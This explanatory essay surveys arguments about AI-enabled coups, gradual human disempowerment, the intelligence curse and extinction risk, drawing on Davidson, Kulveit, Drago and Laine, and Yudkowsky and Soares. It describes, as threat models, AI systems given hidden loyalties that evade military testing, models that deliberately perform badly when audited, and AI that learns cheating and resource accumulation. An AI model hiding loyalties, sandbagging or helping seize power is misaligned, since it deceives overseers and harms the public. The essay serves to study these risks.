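Davidson and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional story. In 2030 the US government merges frontier AI development into a single effort, Project Prometheus, and gives its head, Dr Nathan Reeves, very broad authority. Once the AI can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that are openly loyal to him alone, and nobody inside the project can stop him.

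Reeves then begins to fear that the Pentagon will misuse his technology. An AI adviser that only he can consult suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him, and his AI workforce does this. The armed forces test the systems rigorously, but by now no outside organisation has AI good enough to find the hidden loyalty. The armed forces then deploy the project's drones, tanks and communications. When the president moves to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

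Reeves does not set out to become a dictator, and he can tell himself that he is preventing a war. The scenario also depends on several earlier failures. The government has put all frontier development under one man, no colleague has kept access to the systems he uses, and the military has bought its equipment from a source it cannot check. Changing any one of these would make his plan much harder. The Pentagon's 2026 agreements to use AI from eight companies on its classified systems are a move away from a single source, but having eight suppliers helps less if one is far ahead and the others' products are not good enough to use.

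Davidson and colleagues argue that the danger does not depend on whether Reeves's systems would really be loyal to him. If developers can align AI reliably, they can align it to one man. If Reeves only believes they can, he might still win his coup and lose power to his AI systems later. Knowing that his AI was unreliable would probably deter him, but that protection would disappear as alignment methods improved.

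The three factors may not be equally necessary. Davidson told AXRP that a head of state might be able to stage a coup with openly loyal military AI alone, since the strategy is obvious and needs no brilliant adviser. He was much less sure that exclusive access alone would be enough. A group with exclusive access would most plausibly use it to get loyal systems into the army and government. Without that step, the coup would depend on more speculative ideas about what superintelligence could build. He also called coups by companies more speculative than coups by heads of state, because there are so few historical precedents.

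### How many workers one company could have

Replacing soldiers, officials and researchers would take an enormous amount of AI. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 an AI company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies of a human-level system. Each copy could work all 8,760 hours of the year, almost five times the 1,800 or so that the average American worker works. The copies would therefore be equivalent to between 5 million and 50 billion human workers.

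The number of copies is an estimate of the company's computing power divided by an estimate of the human brain's. Epoch AI, a research organisation, projected that by 2030 the largest AI company would have computing power equal to 100 million H100s, a leading AI chip of the early 2020s. In ordinary use, these would perform roughly 10²³ calculations a second. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ a second. The lower brain estimate gives 10 billion copies, and the higher one gives 1 million. The paper argues that the higher numbers of copies are more plausible, because recent AI progress suggests that matching a brain takes relatively little computation, and because AI that helped with its own development would probably find ways to use less. With 1 to 10 billion copies, the company would have the equivalent of 5 to 50 billion workers.

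They conclude that one company could direct more labour at weapons research or strategy than the whole world does today. This is more plausible at the high end of the range than at the low end. About 20 million people, counted as full-time workers, do research and development of every kind. Fifty billion AI workers would outnumber them 2,500 to one. Five million would be only a quarter as many as the world's researchers, though perhaps more than the number of people in some single field.

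All the figures depend on three assumptions: AI gets at least as much useful work out of each calculation as a brain does, Epoch AI's projection comes true, and the company uses its chips to run copies rather than to train new models. The figures also measure labour rather than results, and a billion engineers would still have to wait for experiments, factories and raw materials.

Anthropic reportedly had about 30,000 agents running at once on one internal platform in 2026. A million copies, the lowest estimate, would be about 33 times as many, and a billion would be more than 30,000 times as many. The comparison is loose, because one platform is only part of one company's capacity and a running agent is not necessarily equal to a human expert. Even so, the upper estimates would require enormous growth in about four years, and the lowest estimate is much easier to imagine.

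### What past coups suggest

Armies and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, according to the data that Davidson and colleagues use. Most happened in countries whose governments combined democratic and autocratic features, and hardly any took place in mature democracies.

One explanation is that soldiers act on what they expect of one another. In his interview with AXRP, Davidson drew on *Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Singh argues that most soldiers want to avoid fighting their comrades and to end up on the winning side, so each one's choice depends on what he thinks the others will do. In a mature democracy, he expects them to uphold the constitution, which gives him a reason to uphold it too. A coup succeeds when enough soldiers come to believe that it already has, even if most of them dislike it.

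Some very small forces have won this way. The report cites coups by 60 soldiers in Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967 and by only 10 in Ghana in 1981. It also cites the 150 who overthrew Gabon's president in the 1960s, although French troops restored him within days. These were young states with weak institutions, so the cases are poor evidence of how few soldiers it would take to seize Washington or Paris. They are better evidence that plotters can succeed without most of the army if it stays in its barracks.

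Davidson applies this to military AI. He thinks a plotter could take power with the secret loyalty of only 10 per cent of a country's military AI if the other 90 per cent did nothing because a constitutional crisis left it unsure whom to obey. Doing nothing would help whoever moved first, even though an engineer might see it as a cautious default.

Established democracies have been less secure against their own elected leaders. In democratic backsliding, a head of government removes the limits on his power step by step, for example by filling courts with loyalists. The process becomes an executive coup if it removes the last effective check, though people may disagree over when that happened. Davidson and colleagues list Venezuela, Hungary and Poland as relatively mature democracies that have backslid. Full descent into dictatorship is rare, and Polish voters removed their governing party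 in 2023. But these cases are probably a better guide to how a rich democracy might fall than coups in which a dozen soldiers take over a capital.

### Taking power through automated armed forces

The main obstacle to a military coup in a country like the United States is that soldiers can refuse to take part. Autonomous weapons could remove that obstacle, and Davidson and colleagues describe four ways this could give very few people control of armed force. Three of them require that the state has widely deployed weapons and robots that operate without soldiers.

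| Route | What would have to be true of the armed forces | What would have to be true of AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Open command | Their AI puts one leader's orders above the law | Nothing special, since the leader acts openly |
| Secret loyalty | They use AI with a hidden loyalty that their tests missed | One developer is so far ahead that outsiders cannot check its models |
| Hacking | Many of their systems share the same weaknesses | One group is far ahead in cyber capabilities |
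| Secret build-up of force | They need not have automated anything | One group alone has AI that can design weapons, and robots and factories to make them |

Open command requires the fewest assumptions about technology. A head of state is often the formal head of the armed forces, and can argue that military equipment has always done what its operators told it to. Davidson conceded on the AXRP podcast that a line-by-line reading of the US Constitution, whose framers did not have to consider soldiers without consciences, might not rule out a robot army loyal to the president. He thought such an army would clearly violate the Constitution's spirit, since the document tries to limit a president's control over the military.

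Hacking and a secret build-up both depend on a very large lead. Hacking would work only if a country's defenders could not find weaknesses that the attackers could, and a secret build-up only if they could not detect a new private arsenal. The authors think a build-up is more plausible if it begins lawfully. A company that dominated AI might first come to dominate manufacturing, and use its factories to make weapons only when the government tried to break it up.

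Davidson said he knew of no weapons manufacturer that had staged a coup with its own products, and he offered two reasons. Manufacturers do not employ the soldiers who use their weapons, and because there are several manufacturers, they would have to conspire. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and a single dominant AI developer would not need to conspire with others. The nearest precedents are the American fruit companies that supported coups in poor Central American countries, but they still needed a local army.

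How soon armies will meet the conditions in the table is uncertain. *Extreme power concentration*, an article from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, reports that users of the forecasting site Metaculus saw a 30 per cent chance that a G20 country would field a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030. One such weapon would be far less than an automated army. Davidson and colleagues expect armed forces to be cautious in peacetime, but think that a rival's rapid progress could make caution look like the greater danger.

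### Coups and backsliding with human armies

AI could also help people take power in more familiar ways, without robot soldiers, partly by making countries less stable. It could bring mass unemployment, tension between great powers and bitter new political disputes, and Davidson and colleagues point to research that links instability with coups. Governments might also depend less on their citizens. Rulers funded by oil tend to be less accountable than those who have to tax a working population, and taxes on AI companies might have the same effect as oil money.

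Many governments have legal powers that they rarely use in full because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, an administration could enforce every rule against its opponents. The leader would no longer need officials who objected, and so would have less need of an ideology or a plausible excuse to keep them cooperating.

An executive coup would still require the leader to beat his opponents politically, and exclusive access to AI matters most here. In one of the report's stories, a head of state brings all frontier AI under a new agency and keeps the best of it for himself. His party wins landslides with perfectly tailored messages, and he uses the courts selectively against his rivals. He stages a cyberattack, blames a foreign power and claims emergency powers. By the time he dissolves the legislature, nobody can effectively oppose him. In another story, the plotters are officers,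 and their plan depends on most of the army taking advice from the same AI system. Whoever controlled that system could mislead everyone at once about whether their colleagues supported a coup, and on Singh's account, that belief decides the outcome.

Both stories assume that AI will be exceptionally good at politics. Davidson told AXRP that he had been surprised by two studies that found AI close to the most persuasive humans. In one, University of Zurich researchers had AI argue with unsuspecting Reddit users. That study seems unlikely to be published because the experiment broke the forum's rules. He thought AI would become good at strategic planning later than at mathematics or programming. A computer can check whether a program runs, but nobody can quickly check whether a plan for winning a power struggle is good. People also learn to discount messages from sources they distrust, so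 a leader's advantage might shrink with use.

A successful coup in one country would not give anyone control of the world. But the post that introduced the report, *AI-enabled coups*, suggests that the best way to take over the world might be to start with a coup in the country that leads in superhuman AI, then use that country's lead to dominate the others. The last step is less well supported than the rest, because other states would have nuclear weapons and would probably have noticed the coup.

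### Taking control without a coup

A small group could also gain control over people without seizing a government. The charity 80,000 Hours describes three dynamics that could concentrate power. The first is a power grab, such as a coup. The second is economic, where some people become so rich that institutions depend on them or can no longer restrain them. The third is interference with what everyone else knows, so that people do not notice what is happening or cannot organise against it. Experts the charity consulted disagreed about which matters most. The charity considers the third the least studied and doubts that this dynamic would be enough on its own.

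Its fictional example begins in 2029, when a company called Apex AI builds a system that can do AI research as well as human scientists. Competitors in the United States and China are only months behind. The US government responds by putting all American AI development under an Oversight Council of officials and company executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

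By 2032 AI companies generate most of the federal government's tax revenue. The president wants to stop Apex from merging with its rival Paradox, which would give the combined company 60 per cent of the country's AI computing power. The council's economic models predict that blocking the merger would cause a collapse and let China overtake the United States. Members of the public who ask their own AI assistants get much the same answer, since nearly all the assistants come from Apex or Paradox, and the president gives up. By 2035 the executives hardly need to seize control of the council, though they could.

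No one in the story breaks the constitution, and Apex has a minority of the votes. Its power comes from having built the systems that the other members use to learn what their options are. A court would struggle to find an illegal act, and citizens could not easily get independent information. The scenario depends on everybody having to rely on the same two companies, because subtly biased advice is most dangerous where nobody can compare it with anything else. A foreign model, a competent statistics office or a few suspicious economists could expose the false forecasts.

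*AI 2027*, a widely discussed scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, has a similar committee in its "slowdown" ending, the more hopeful of the two. Developers pause long enough to build superintelligence that does what it is told. Humanity survives and grows very rich, but a small committee of government officials and company leaders controls the systems. This would count as capture if courts, voters and the legislature could no longer overrule the committee. In that case, its members might still govern well, or disagree enough to restrain one another, but no one else could make them do so.

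### Outgrowing the world

Wealth could concentrate power across borders too. 80,000 Hours calls one version "outgrowing the world", where a country or company with a monopoly on advanced AI grows faster than everyone else until it owns nearly everything. In the Apex story's more modest version, the American economy triples while others stagnate. A country that began with a quarter of the world's output would then have half.

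Suppose instead that a country with 25 per cent of world output grows by 50 per cent a year, and the rest of the world by 3 per cent. The country's output starts at one third of everyone else's combined, and the ratio rises by about 46 per cent a year, because 1.5 divided by 1.03 is about 1.46. The country has half of world output in just under three years and 90 per cent in just under nine. After 15 years it has 98.9 per cent, and it passes 99 per cent shortly afterwards. Over those 15 years the rest of the world's output grows by about 56 per cent, but its share of the total falls from 75 per cent to about 1 per cent.

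The result depends almost entirely on the growth rate. At 10 per cent a year, roughly what China achieved in its fastest decades, the same country would need about 87 years to reach 99 per cent. Growth of 50 per cent a year would double the economy about every 20 months and make it more than 400 times as large in 15 years. AI might speed up research and replace workers, but the country would also need far more energy, minerals, factories and places to put them. If any of these grew more slowly, it would slow the rest.

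The gap between the country and its competitors would also have to last. Technology usually spreads through trade, copying, emigration and espionage. 80,000 Hours says that to prevent this, the country would have to give up some of the gains from trade, and all its companies and citizens would have to keep its technology from foreigners. Its leaders would also have to ignore the precedent they were setting, since a faction within the country could later try to outgrow everyone else in the same way. The charity also thinks a country would have to start with more than half of world output. No country today has more than a quarter, so the example above starts below that threshold. For the first three years of that example, the rest of the world would still be richer in total than the leader and would have strong reasons to catch up, restrict its imports or threaten it.

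A company would start from a much smaller share of world output. Walmart has the highest revenue of any company, equal to about 0.6 per cent of world output. A company that started with that share and grew at the same 50 per cent a year would need about 26 years to reach 99 per cent, and governments could tax it, regulate it or break it up at any time during those years. A company therefore seems more likely to become rich enough to influence one government than to outgrow the world. Influencing one government would take a much smaller share of the world's wealth and much less time.

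80,000 Hours also considers a race into space, in which the first country or company to send out probes might claim resources that nobody could later take back. The charity is unsure whether the head start would last, because a later competitor could build faster probes.

### Whether institutions and rivals would resist

Most people in power would lose from someone else's coup. Legislators, judges, generals, rival companies and foreign governments all have reasons to resist, and many would have their own AI. Anyone who holds this view therefore needs to explain why they would fail to stop it.

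Davidson and colleagues accept that a small group would find it hard to take over a country if everyone had similar AI, but they argue that access may become so unequal that others cannot compete. Auditors cannot find what a much stronger system has hidden, and people may not know that a stronger system exists, because a company can keep one for internal use. In the most extreme case, the model could deliberately perform badly when outsiders test it.

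They also argue that resistance would be slow. Competition lawsuits can take years, and a monopoly is not by itself illegal in the United States. Delaying a political decision is usually easier than bringing one about, which helps a company that only needs the government to do nothing. In the legal fight over Anthropic, for example, a federal judge struck down one of the Pentagon's designations nearly six months after the department made it. This was fairly quick by American standards, and it shows that a court can still rule against a determined administration. But it took longer than the four months in which Davidson thought automated research might produce three years of progress.

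These replies are strongest if one project has a large and growing lead. 80,000 Hours grants that power might stay dispersed if AI research speeds up only slightly or if competitors catch up quickly. Would-be rulers might also distrust their own AI too much to risk a coup. Davidson and colleagues agree that the danger is much greater with one project than with several, and they believe early precautions could make it very low. They do not think competition between companies would be enough. A head of state could buy military AI from five rival developers and still require every system to obey him.

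## The view that people lose control without anyone taking it

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture even if AI improved only gradually and each system did what its operator asked. Unlike a coup, this would not require anyone to want power or think they must take it. Companies, officials and private individuals would hand over one task after another, usually for sensible reasons, until nobody could take them back.

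### Why institutions serve people

The argument begins with why markets and governments serve people as well as they do. This is partly because people influence them deliberately, by voting, choosing what to buy, going on strike and boycotting companies. But institutions also depend on people's work, and whoever needs that work has a reason to keep people alive, educated and reasonably cooperative. Davidson and colleagues made this point about rulers. Kulveit and colleagues apply it to businesses and culture as well, and think this dependence may matter more than voting. They think people overlook it because every society has had it.

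If AI could do the work better and more cheaply, the dependence on people would end. People's deliberate influence would weaken too, because much of its force comes from that dependence. Strikes would lose their force, and so would consumer choice, since most people get their spending money from work. Elections could continue, but a government would find it easier to ignore the result.

The authors acknowledge that today's institutions can be unjust, and point out that states have seized property, revoked rights and driven people to genocide. But systems that failed to meet basic human needs have tended to collapse eventually because they depended on human labour, and AI could remove that dependence.

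### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the US economy, and pay for labour has made up around 60 per cent of national income for over a century. People therefore do most of the work and buy most of what it produces. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the harder ones. A calculator does the arithmetic, but somebody has to know which sum to do. Much of Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on their expectation that AI will do both kinds of task, which would leave displaced workers with no obvious work to move into.

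Employers would have several reasons to switch from human workers to AI. They can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. They pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human staff, but face few equivalents for AI. Expectations could also speed up the change. If students think AI will soon do accountancy, fewer will study it, and companies will have fewer accountants to hire and more reason to use AI.

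The result could be *relative disempowerment*, in which people grow richer but have less and less say over what the economy produces. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Entertainment might then be almost free while housing was unaffordable.

### The state and culture

States need citizens to pay taxes, provide security and administer the law. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need helped make governments more responsive. A state that wanted productive workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. South Korea and Taiwan educated their people under autocratic governments and became democracies about two generations later.

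A government might automate its offices and police because AI was cheaper and less corrupt, with no intention of staging a coup. Crime might fall and public services might improve. But ministers might come to rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing laws meant. Citizens could still vote and complain, but they might need AI to understand the government's replies.

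Culture here means beliefs and customs as well as art and media. Ideas have always depended on people to spread, which limited the harm they could do, because an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote, selected and passed on most of what people read and watched, a harmful idea could keep spreading even as its human followers declined.

An early case is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. People could then get other companies' models to behave like Sydney with a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and people spread the story themselves because they found it interesting. Developers now usually adjust their models to prevent such behaviour, so the case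 also shows people correcting the problem.

Human culture could flourish and still lose influence. Some proponents of this view draw a comparison with Indigenous peoples in North America. Many Indigenous artists there have more tools and larger audiences than before, but their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live. The cultural part of the argument is the hardest to test, partly because culture shapes the preferences people would use to judge it.

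### How losses spread

Economies, states and cultures can correct one another. Governments regulate companies, and public opinion restrains governments. But companies can also influence governments and the public. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to influence both laws and attitudes to smoking. Kulveit and colleagues expect businesses that profit from replacing people to lobby for rules that let them replace more.

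Solving a problem in one area can also weaken people's control in another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. This solves the immediate problem of poverty, but people who used to finance the state now depend on it and have lost one way to put pressure on it. Similarly, a government that protects people from manipulative AI content gains more power over what they read.

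This example uses invented numbers to show how a state's incentives could change. At first the state collects 100 billion a year, 80 billion from taxes on wages and 20 billion from three AI companies of equal size. Later it collects 200 billion a year, but only 20 billion comes from taxes on wages. In both periods it can run a school programme that costs 5 billion a year and raises wages by a tenth. A general strike stops wage taxes for a month but does not affect the AI companies.

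| Billions a year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from taxes on wages | 80 | 20 |
| Revenue from the three AI companies | 20 | 180 |
| Net effect of the school programme on the budget | +3 | −3 |
| Revenue lost in a month-long general strike | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| Revenue lost if one AI company leaves | 6.7 | 60 |

At first the programme pays for itself by bringing in an extra 8 billion in wage taxes. Once wage taxes fall below 50 billion, it no longer does, even though the state is richer and can afford it more easily. In the first period, a finance minister would worry as much about a general strike as about losing an AI company, but by the second, losing the company would cost 36 times as much as a strike.

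The government still has reasons to listen to citizens. They can vote it out, and a party that promised to spend the 180 billion on them might win easily. Ministers may also care about people. But the government no longer has a financial reason to listen, which applied even to governments that did not care about people and did not hold elections.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, give this problem its best-known name. Countries rich in oil or minerals tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, which economists call the "resource curse". One explanation is that a ruler who lives on oil money gains little from educating people. Drago and Laine argue that AI that can replace human labour would give governments and companies similar incentives. They expect AI companies to collect income from the whole economy,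 much as an oil state does from its wells.

Their concern is broader than inequality between rich and poor. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an earlier essay that they revised for the series, argues that society as a whole would have less reason to care about human beings. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.)

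Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30 per cent of Norway's revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's, and mining provides about a third of revenue in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They say the curse will be taking hold when national budgets look more like those of resource states than like the OECD average.

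Their own examples show this is a poor warning sign by itself. Norway and Congo depend on resources to almost the same degree, but Norway is one of the world's richest countries and Congo one of the poorest. *The Intelligence Curse* also cites research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person and each had one autocrat in power for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

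Norway had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil, and it now has a public fund worth over $300,000 per citizen. This suggests that it matters a great deal whether a country builds good institutions before the new money arrives. Eibl and Hertog argue that Oman's government built a welfare state because it feared revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would work as well against a ruler with AI surveillance and armed drones, and they note that he could withdraw his concessions once the threat had passed, so they place more hope in democracy.

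The analogy with oil has other limits, some of which make AI look worse. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and people still have to manage the wells and the army. Neither would necessarily be true of AI. But an oil state sells to foreigners who earn their living elsewhere. If AI replaced workers everywhere, it is less clear who would buy its output. Drago and Laine answer that companies, governments and very rich people could trade with one another. Competition between AI developers might also push prices down, so that much of the benefit went to users rather than owners. *The Intelligence Curse* rejects the idea that the outcome is inevitable, and calls for technology that keeps people economically useful and for stronger democratic institutions.

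### Why competition makes it hard to turn back

Even if people saw this happening, they might find it hard to stop, because each of them might have to stop alone. Suppose a freight company charges 100 and has costs of 96, including 6 for staff who review its AI system's decisions. A competitor dismisses its reviewers and cuts its price to 95. It now makes a profit of 5, while the first company would lose 1 if it matched the price. Soon no company has reviewers, although every manager might have preferred that all companies keep them.

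A law that required all freight companies to keep reviewers would solve this within one country, but foreign companies might not have to obey it. Kulveit and colleagues fear that if some countries gave up the gains from AI, the most powerful economies would be those whose people had the least influence. They also expect companies to try harder to get around a rule the more it costs them. Good intentions in one company or country are therefore not enough, but competition doesn't make coordination impossible, since governments have sometimes agreed on common limits, such as labour standards and arms treaties.

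David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that he expects politicians to promise to protect jobs and keep humans in charge, but to find that they cannot do so without falling behind other countries. He also thinks mass unemployment could make democracies less tolerant of protest. Today most people have to go to work, which limits how often they can block roads. If 30 or 40 per cent of people had nothing else to do, he thinks a government of any party might restrict protest simply to keep functioning.

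### Accumulated damage and sudden collapse

The idea that a catastrophe could build up slowly is older than *Gradual Disempowerment*. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes between decisive and accumulative risk. A *decisive* catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system destroying humanity in pursuit of its goal. In an *accumulative* catastrophe, smaller harms weaken society over many years until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

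Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1 per cent own over 70 per cent of the world's wealth, and fake videos and propaganda have left people unsure what to believe. Governments watch their citizens closely, and household devices have many security flaws. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents, a blackout that a healthier society might have survived. Markets crash and riots follow. Because nobody trusts official information, governments struggle to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

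This differs from gradual disempowerment in how it ends. Kasirzadeh describes a society that breaks down, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe one that may keep growing and working smoothly but no longer serves people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) likewise treats permanent disempowerment as possible without a civilisation-wide disaster. It counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their practical ability to shape important goals, challenge decisions and revise how society uses AI, and have no realistic way of ever regaining it. A world in which AI does nearly all the work would not qualify if voters could still change the arrangement.

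Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast trouble can spread, but not that the damage would be permanent, since most of those economies recovered. She also accepts that her model is complicated, and argues that this makes it more realistic. The complexity also makes the model harder to test, since she leaves the thresholds beyond which a society could not recover for later work to identify.

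Her distinction is useful for deciding how to regulate AI. Governments might guard against a decisive catastrophe by controlling a few advanced AI projects, but they would need many regulators to notice accumulating harms, each watching its own sector and sharing what it found.

### Property, votes and better advice

People whose labour is worthless may still own property. Retirees live on savings and pensions, and few fear that younger people will take their homes. If humans owned the AI systems, or shares in the companies that ran them, they would receive the profits. Duvenaud imagines a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times the size of today's. If it were 1,000 times as large and people kept 1 per cent of it, their share would be ten times the size of today's entire economy.

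He replies that they would depend on the goodwill of an economy they neither ran nor understood. Their income might also buy less than it seemed to. If it rose tenfold while AI-run businesses pushed up the price of land a hundredfold, it would buy a tenth as much land. Duvenaud expects life to be comfortable for a long time before such shortages begin, and he admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people would not keep a small share forever. The comparison with retirees is perhaps less reassuring than it seems, because the voters, judges and police who protect retirees mostly expect to retire one day themselves.

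Voting could protect people without property, and a government with enormous revenue from AI could afford to support them. Duvenaud worries that citizens who lived on the same public fund would have a reason to silence one another, because every payment to one group would leave less for the rest, but he concedes that they could also campaign together for a larger fund. It is harder to say whether people would keep their votes once nobody needed their labour, though the history of oil states suggests that countries with strong democracies have a better chance.

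A group can lose relative power and still become better off. European aristocrats fell behind industrialists, but their descendants have medicine, heating and safety that no medieval duke could buy. Duvenaud is less optimistic about the same history. He believes English landowners became slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country grew much richer, even though they had owned the land and had the best political connections. Kings who once held absolute power became figureheads. We can't conclude much about AI from either reading, because landowners could invest in factories or marry into industrial families, and the people who replaced them also needed food and somewhere to live. AI systems would need electricity and land, but not farms or hospitals.

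AI could also help citizens defend themselves. An assistant that explained a tax bill, compared politicians' promises with their votes or drafted an appeal would give ordinary people advice similar to what rich people already buy. Duvenaud thinks politicians who use AI will represent their voters better, at least at first. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that could argue for people's interests and keep up with other AI systems. This seems one of the more promising remedies, since it uses the competition instead of trying to stop it. It would work only if the delegates were about as capable as the systems they faced, and if people could tell when their delegate was representing them badly.

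### Whether people would stay passive

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, argues that the gradual accounts leave out how societies respond to new technology. He examines Kasirzadeh's scenario and *Gradual Disempowerment* in detail, and objects that both describe feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows or reverses the process. In his view, they treat people as onlookers while technology leads society to disaster, so they do not adequately explain how the disaster would happen.

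He expects resistance instead. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike partly to limit the use of AI. The workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier groups. He also thinks the European Union's welfare systems and labour rules may soften the shock, and that the Communist Party's grip on China's economy lets it control how companies deploy AI. He coins the term *social singularity* for a point when people's expectations of superhuman AI cause an upheaval strong enough to change the technology's course, possibly before such AI exists.

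The criticism is persuasive against any claim that the whole world will move smoothly in one direction, but it is less fair to say that the accounts have no mechanism. Kulveit and colleagues explain why companies would replace people and why this would weaken people's influence, and they consider attempts to resist through the state or culture. They do not convincingly explain why all those attempts would fail in every country. Resistance might still fail. The machine-breakers did not stop mechanisation, and Jedlička himself says that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades. On Duvenaud's account, unrest could even persuade a government to take away people's freedoms. Jedlička does not rule out disempowerment, and thinks events could follow the gradual accounts for years before a sudden upheaval.

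*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a more specific mechanism, in which governments attend to visible crises and neglect slow problems. Each emergency takes money and experts away from long-term work, so officials delegate more of that work to AI, until the institution has no one left who could question the results. In Sahoo's simulation, institutions reach the point of no return in 15 to 20 years without countermeasures and in 25 to 35 years with common ones. The process is plausible and will be familiar to people who have seen a department lose its specialists. The time estimates deserve little weight, because they come from equations Sahoo chose rather than from observations of real governments.

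### Jobs and delegation in 2025 and 2026

The world of 2026 is far from the end point that these writers describe. People still do most paid work, and most households still live mainly on wages. AI has replaced some tasks, and companies have announced lay-offs that the public blames on it, but Jedlička points out that the lay-offs could have other causes, such as bad business decisions. The true cause matters a great deal to the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, but it matters less to Jedlička's than whom people blame, because blame brings them onto the streets.

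Even accurate employment figures would be a poor early test of this view. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model, based on simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise at first and then collapse before AI can do every task. Healthy wages in 2026 are therefore compatible with both their forecast and a much more ordinary future. Job losses in a few occupations would also fit both, since earlier technologies destroyed jobs and people found others. A lasting fall in labour's share of national income across many countries, with displaced workers finding no new kinds of work, would support their view more strongly.

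Delegation is even harder to measure, because people can rely on AI without losing control to it. *Who's in Charge* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, notes that following an assistant's advice does not necessarily leave someone worse off, and focuses on advice that distorts people's picture of reality or leads them to judgments that are not really their own. It also suggests that teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone well before AI works independently. If the people in those teams mostly approve what the AI proposes, important work could drift away from human values while humans still appear to be doing it.

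The attack on Hugging Face is the clearest recent case of delegation going wrong. OpenAI lost track of what it had delegated to its agents, but it could still take it back.

Researchers have not yet agreed on how to detect that more serious loss. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that gradual disempowerment lacks a clear formal definition even within military AI, and warns that armed forces might notice it only after giving up their authority. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much money they spend without supervision and how complex new laws become. These figures would be useful, but they would not show whether people could reverse the change. A survey of AI use would count two hospitals as the same if both let AI schedule all their operations, even if only one kept staff who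 could do the job when the system failed.

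## The view that extinction is the main danger

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if any company or government builds superintelligence with methods like today's, nobody will control it and everybody will die. By contrast, Davidson and colleagues, who fear obedient AI in the hands of a few people, and Kulveit and colleagues, who fear what could happen when everyone has it, both expect AI systems to keep doing roughly what their operators ask.

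Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, and Soares is its president. Soares was one of the first people to use the term "AI alignment", in 2014, and spent the next decade working on the technical problem. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame's *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), the book marks the point where he gave up on a technical solution. He told the magazine that the title is like a warning that passengers will die if their bus goes over a cliff. A tree might catch the bus, he said, but they should stop it first and discuss the odds afterwards.

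### Why the race would have no winner

The argument starts from how developers make AI. They train a system on an enormous number of hard problems and reinforce whatever works, instead of writing its goals into it line by line. Soares told Exame that such systems learn tendencies rather than instructions, and that useful tendencies can include cheating and accumulating resources. Developers can reward a good result but have much less control over which tendency produced it.

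If so, it makes little difference who trains the AI. The book's website has a page titled *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?* The page's answer is no, because "The AI’s preferences aren’t sneezed onto it by whoever’s standing closest." A dictator, a cautious company and an elected government would all end up with an AI whose preferences none of them had chosen.

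Engineers usually deal with this kind of problem by trial and error. Yudkowsky and Soares think that will not work here, because people can learn from a failure only if they survive it. In Soares's view, today's systems are safe because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity, but once a system could succeed, there would be no second attempt at alignment. The website compares AI developers unfavourably with the operators of the Chernobyl reactor, who at least had safety manuals and a good theory of how their reactor worked.

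An older essay, *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), made a similar point about the fear that a "Dr. Evil" might use superintelligent AI. It argued that this would be very good news, because it would mean that somebody could control such an AI at all. It warned instead of a race between a "Dr. Good", who understands that a badly designed AI could escape control, and a "Dr. Amoral", who doesn't let this danger slow him down.

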